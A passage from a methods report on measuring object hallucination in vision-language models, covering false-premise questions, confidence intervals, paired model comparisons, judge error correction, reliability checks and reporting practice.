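| Sceptical | 88% | 4% | 62% | 6% |
| Accurate | 95% | 8% | 96% | 15% |

On the neutral questions alone, the models score almost the same. The gullible and sceptical models are both 92% accurate, with the same d′ but opposite response biases, and the accurate model is 93.5% accurate. If the tester used only questions that presuppose an absent object, the sceptical model would score highest, with 94% correct compared with the accurate model's 85%.

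Two differences distinguish the models properly. The first is how much more often a model accepts false premises when the wording becomes leading. The second is how much less often it accepts objects that are really there, which shows whether it also rejects more true premises.

| Model | Rise in false acceptance | Fall in true acceptance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gullible | 58 points | −3 points | 55 points |
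| Sceptical | 2 points | 26 points | 28 points |
| Accurate | 7 points | −1 point | 6 points |

The sum measures how much the leading wording narrows the gap between the model's acceptance rates for present and absent objects. It would be zero if the wording raised both rates by the same number of points. The gullible model's 99% is close to the maximum, which left its acceptance of present objects little room to rise, so its sum partly reflects that limit.

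False premises barely change the sceptical model's answers, but it now rejects 152 of the 400 real objects, compared with 48 under neutral wording. Poor vision probably didn't cause the extra 104 rejections, because the model accepted more of the same objects in the same images under neutral wording. Repeating a sample of the neutral questions would show how many answers change even when the wording stays the same.

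The same results imply a different mix of errors in real use. Suppose that 95% of the presupposing questions from real users concern objects that are in the picture. Out of 1,000 such questions, the accurate model would wrongly reject 38 objects that are present and accept about 8 that are absent. The gullible model would reject about 10 and accept 35. Their totals are nearly equal, so the choice between these two models depends on which error does more harm. The sceptical model would make about 364 errors, nearly all of them rejections of objects that are present.

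### How precise are 400 images?

The accurate model wrongly accepted 32 of 400 absent objects under neutral wording, or 8%. For a share p measured on n independent questions, the usual 95% interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The 8% rate across all 400 questions has a margin of error of ±2.7 points. The random and scene-suggested halves have 200 questions each, so an 8% rate in either half would have a margin of about 3.8 points.

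The formula fails when a model makes no errors, because the interval then has zero width. If the true error rate were p, the chance of no errors in n questions would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The tester can therefore use 3/n as an approximate upper limit at 95% confidence. With no errors in 400 questions, that limit is 0.75%, assuming the labels are right.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the usual confidence interval on simulated results, where they knew the true rate. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples were worse. Wilson's method, which this report used for the PVFH-Bench audit, performed well even on small samples. For 32 errors in 400, it gives an interval of 5.7% to 11.1%. The choice of method matters little at this size but a great deal for a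 category with 20 questions.

#### Questions about the same image

These formulas all assume that the questions are independent. A dark or cluttered photograph may make all four of its questions harder, so the 1,600 answers carry less information than they would if each were about a different photograph. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for related questions made the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) three times larger on a reading test with many questions per passage, but only 10% larger on another reading test.

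If each image has m questions and the average correlation between their scores is r, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With four questions and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.9, and the 1,600 answers are worth about 840 independent ones. A tester can avoid estimating r by resampling whole images:

1. Draw 400 images at random from the test, allowing repeats, and keep all four answers for each image drawn.
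2. Recalculate the acceptance rates and the differences between them.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Use the range that contains the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the same idea for paraphrases, resampling questions together with all their rewordings. It also compares two samples of answers from the same model, which is a useful check for any test because a method that often finds a difference between them is too sensitive.

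Resampling images, a form of bootstrapping, is also unreliable for very small tests. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals missed the true rate too often in small samples. They recommend Bayesian methods for small sets of related questions.

#### Comparing two models

Suppose the gullible model gives 48 false yes answers to neutral questions and the accurate model gives 32. If the tester treats the two results as separate samples, the difference is 4 points ± 4.1, so the gullible model may not really be worse.

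But both models answered the same questions. Say that both were wrong on 24, only the gullible model was wrong on another 24, and only the accurate model was wrong on 8. The 24 shared errors reveal nothing about which model is better. If b and c are the numbers of questions that only one model got wrong, the standard error of the difference is:

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With b = 24, c = 8 and n = 400, the standard error is 1.4 points. The interval becomes 4 points ± 2.7, so the gullible model is probably worse. Miller calls the gain from this paired comparison "free" because it needs no more questions. The comparison does require the answers to individual questions, so benchmark builders have a good reason to publish them.

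The same formula works for comparing two wordings on one model, and it helps in planning how many images to use. If two models disagree on about 8% of the questions, as here, 400 images give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 4 points. Detecting 2 points would take nearly 1,600 images (this report's calculations from Miller's sample-size formula). Miller's own example, with different assumptions, requires 969 questions to detect a difference of 3 points.

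Without reasoning, Qwen3.5-Plus leads Seed-2.0-Lite by 6.2 points on PVFH-Bench's hardest question. With 258 images, the margin of error on that lead is ±7.8 points if the two models' results are treated as independent samples. The published totals therefore can't establish which model is better, although a paired comparison of their answers on each image might.

A ranking of ten models involves 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, testing each pair at the usual 5% level would still produce about two apparent differences on average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) therefore combines question-level pairing with a correction for the number of comparisons. Testers don't have to program any of this themselves, because *evalci* (2026) is a software library for paired and clustered comparisons. According to its paper,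 every method in the library is decades old.

#### Random answers

Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces the noise from random variation in the model's answers. In an example from Miller, two answers per question reduce the total variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores, since that changes the behaviour being tested. Someone who will use the model at its default temperature should test it at that temperature.

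### Errors from the judge and the template

The interval of ±2.7 points accounts only for the choice of images. A different judge or neutral question could move the result further. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, studied text tasks judged by language models. In applications on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that accounted for the choice of judge and prompt wording. Adding more questions shrinks the reported interval but not the error from using a single judge or prompt, so the interval understates the total error by a larger proportion.

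To limit the effect of any one question's wording, a tester can write perhaps five neutral templates and five that presuppose the object is present. Each image is randomly assigned one template of each kind, and the same two are used to ask about both the present and the absent object. The tester can then check whether one template produces most of the errors.

For the judge, people need to score a sample of the answers too. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a long-established correction that uses such a sample. Let s be the share of real acceptances that the judge marks as acceptances, and f the share of real rejections that it wrongly marks the same way. Then:

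corrected rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

If the judge has s = 95% and f = 3%, the correction changes the accurate model's 15% acceptance of false premises to 13.0% and the gullible model's 70% to 72.8%. Its accuracy depends on the estimates of s and f, which may differ between models. For example, a judge might always classify "There is no chair" correctly but misclassify answers from a model that says the chair is absent and then describes a stool. The human sample should therefore include answers from every model, with enough acceptances and enough rejections to estimate both rates.

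### Reliability and validity

Precise results can still be wrong or depend on one form of words. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Measurers*, borrowed four checks from psychological testing and applied them to hallucination benchmarks:

- Retest reliability is the correlation between models' scores on two runs with different random seeds.
- Parallel-form reliability is the correlation between scores on the original questions and on a reworded version.
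- Content validity is the share of sampled items with a clear question and a correct reference answer.
- Criterion validity is the correlation between the automatic scores and scores from people who checked the models' answers.

A test is reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what it should. Yan and colleagues tested 20 versions of nine open models, all from 2024 or earlier. The table shows three of their four measures, where 1 is the best possible value.

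| Benchmark | Task | Retest | Parallel form | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Yes/no | 1.000 | 0.356 | 0.963 |
| AMBER | Yes/no | 0.999 | 0.364 | 0.932 |
| AMBER | Description | 0.938 | 0.533 | 0.877 |
| OpenCHAIR | Description | 0.990 | 0.551 | 0.682 |
| MMHal | Free answer | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.752 |
| GAVIE | Free answer | 0.909 | 0.914 | 0.794 |
| HQH | Free answer | 0.998 | 0.986 | 0.956 |

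POPE is almost perfectly repeatable, but rewording its questions changed the scores a great deal. Qwen-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 50.0%, and its yes rate from 32.5% to 2.1%, so it answered no to nearly every reworded question.

When the request changed from "Describe the image." to "Provide a description of the image.", the average answer from one version of InstructBLIP fell from 105 words to 10, and the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated fell from 15.1% to 3.7%. The two requests mean the same thing, so this drop is a strong argument for reporting length and coverage with any hallucination rate.

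POPE scored 0.84 for content validity, and AMBER's yes/no questions scored 0.90. Neuhaus and Hein relabelled all of POPE and found that about 14.5% of its labels were wrong or ambiguous (this report's average over the three versions), which is consistent with POPE's score.

Yan and colleagues built HQH in response to these findings. It has 4,000 human-reviewed, free-answer questions in eight categories, such as existence, colour and spatial relations. Its judge first checks whether the main answer matches the reference and then counts any other false claims, instead of giving an overall hallucination score. HQH does well on the framework, which is expected because its builders designed it with the framework in mind.

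#### Limits of the framework

The low parallel-form values for yes/no tests probably overstate their unreliability. Yan and colleagues reworded free-answer questions with synonyms, but they negated yes/no questions, which reversed the correct answer. A question like "Is there no chair in the image?" is harder to understand, and a reply of "no" can mean "no, there isn't one". Trouble with negation may therefore explain part of the low values. The values of 0.356 for POPE and 0.986 for HQH come from very different changes in wording, so they aren't a fair comparison of the two formats.

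Correlation is also unaffected by changes that shift every model's score equally. If a new wording lowered each score by 20 points, parallel-form reliability would still be 1, even though every estimate of the error rate would have changed. Correlation can also be high across models of very different quality while the order of the best few is unstable. Testers should publish the change in each model's score alongside the correlation.

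A perfect retest result proves even less, since a program that always answered yes would get the same score every time. Yan and colleagues describe their framework as a first attempt. They note that some measures designed for human tests may not suit AI, and say they haven't yet examined whether the items within a benchmark give consistent results.

The checks are easy to add to the 400-image test. The tester can run all the questions twice, compare results between templates, have people audit the labels, and compare the judge's verdicts with human verdicts.

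### Keeping some images private

Developers may train on a public benchmark, deliberately or not, and testers may tune prompts on it. A private test set helps detect both. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Gautam, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) analysed a competition on questions about endoscopy images. The system that led on the main test set came third on a private set of 500 new images, though the differences were small. One team reported that many images appeared in both the training and test data, because the organizers had divided the data by question and each image had many questions.

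The crossed test carries the same risk because every image has four questions, so any split into public and private parts should keep all the questions about an image together. NIST has announced a programme that goes further by running volunteers' models on data developers can't see, starting with three image-analysis tasks for vision-language models.

### What the test costs, and when to use a simpler one

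Checking the objects takes the most human work. If the tester started from COCO's labels and found as many wrong and ambiguous cases as Neuhaus and Hein did, they would need about 550 candidate images to get 400 in which both objects are clear. Two people checking two objects in each image would make 2,200 judgements. At an assumed 20 seconds per judgement, that is about 12 hours of work, not counting the time to settle disagreements or write the questions. Each model then has to answer 1,600 questions, or 4,800 if each question is asked three times.

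That is affordable for a benchmark that many people will use, but excessive for some purposes. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance, recognizes that automated tests can't meet every objective but may suit organizations short of time, expertise or resources. Smaller tests are enough in several cases:

- To show that a weakness exists, a few verified failures suffice.
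- If a product always asks the same neutral question, the presupposing questions add little. The tester can spend the effort on more images from the product's own use.
- If the expected difference is large, 100 images may be plenty. The gullible model's 70% acceptance of false premises would have a margin of about 9 points, which still leaves it far above the accurate model's 15%.
- To check whether an update has made a model worse, a developer can rerun a fixed set of neutral questions and compare H and F with the previous version.

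None of these shortcuts justifies dropping the questions about present objects when the claim is that a model has become more accurate.

### What to report

A reader needs the following to interpret a result or recalculate it for another use:

- The hit rate (H) and false-yes rate (F), with counts, for each wording and each kind of absent object.
- The base rate in the test and, if the result is meant to predict errors in use, the base rate there.
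- The exact wording of every template, the permitted answers, the temperature and the scoring rule.
- How people or programs verified the absent objects, how many labels an audit found to be wrong, and how the test treats ambiguous objects.
- Coverage and answer length for free descriptions, or the refusal rate on matched harmless requests for safety tests.
- A 95% interval for each rate, calculated by image, and paired intervals for differences between models.
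- For a method that claims to reduce hallucination, the result of a sham baseline that only changes how often the model answers yes.
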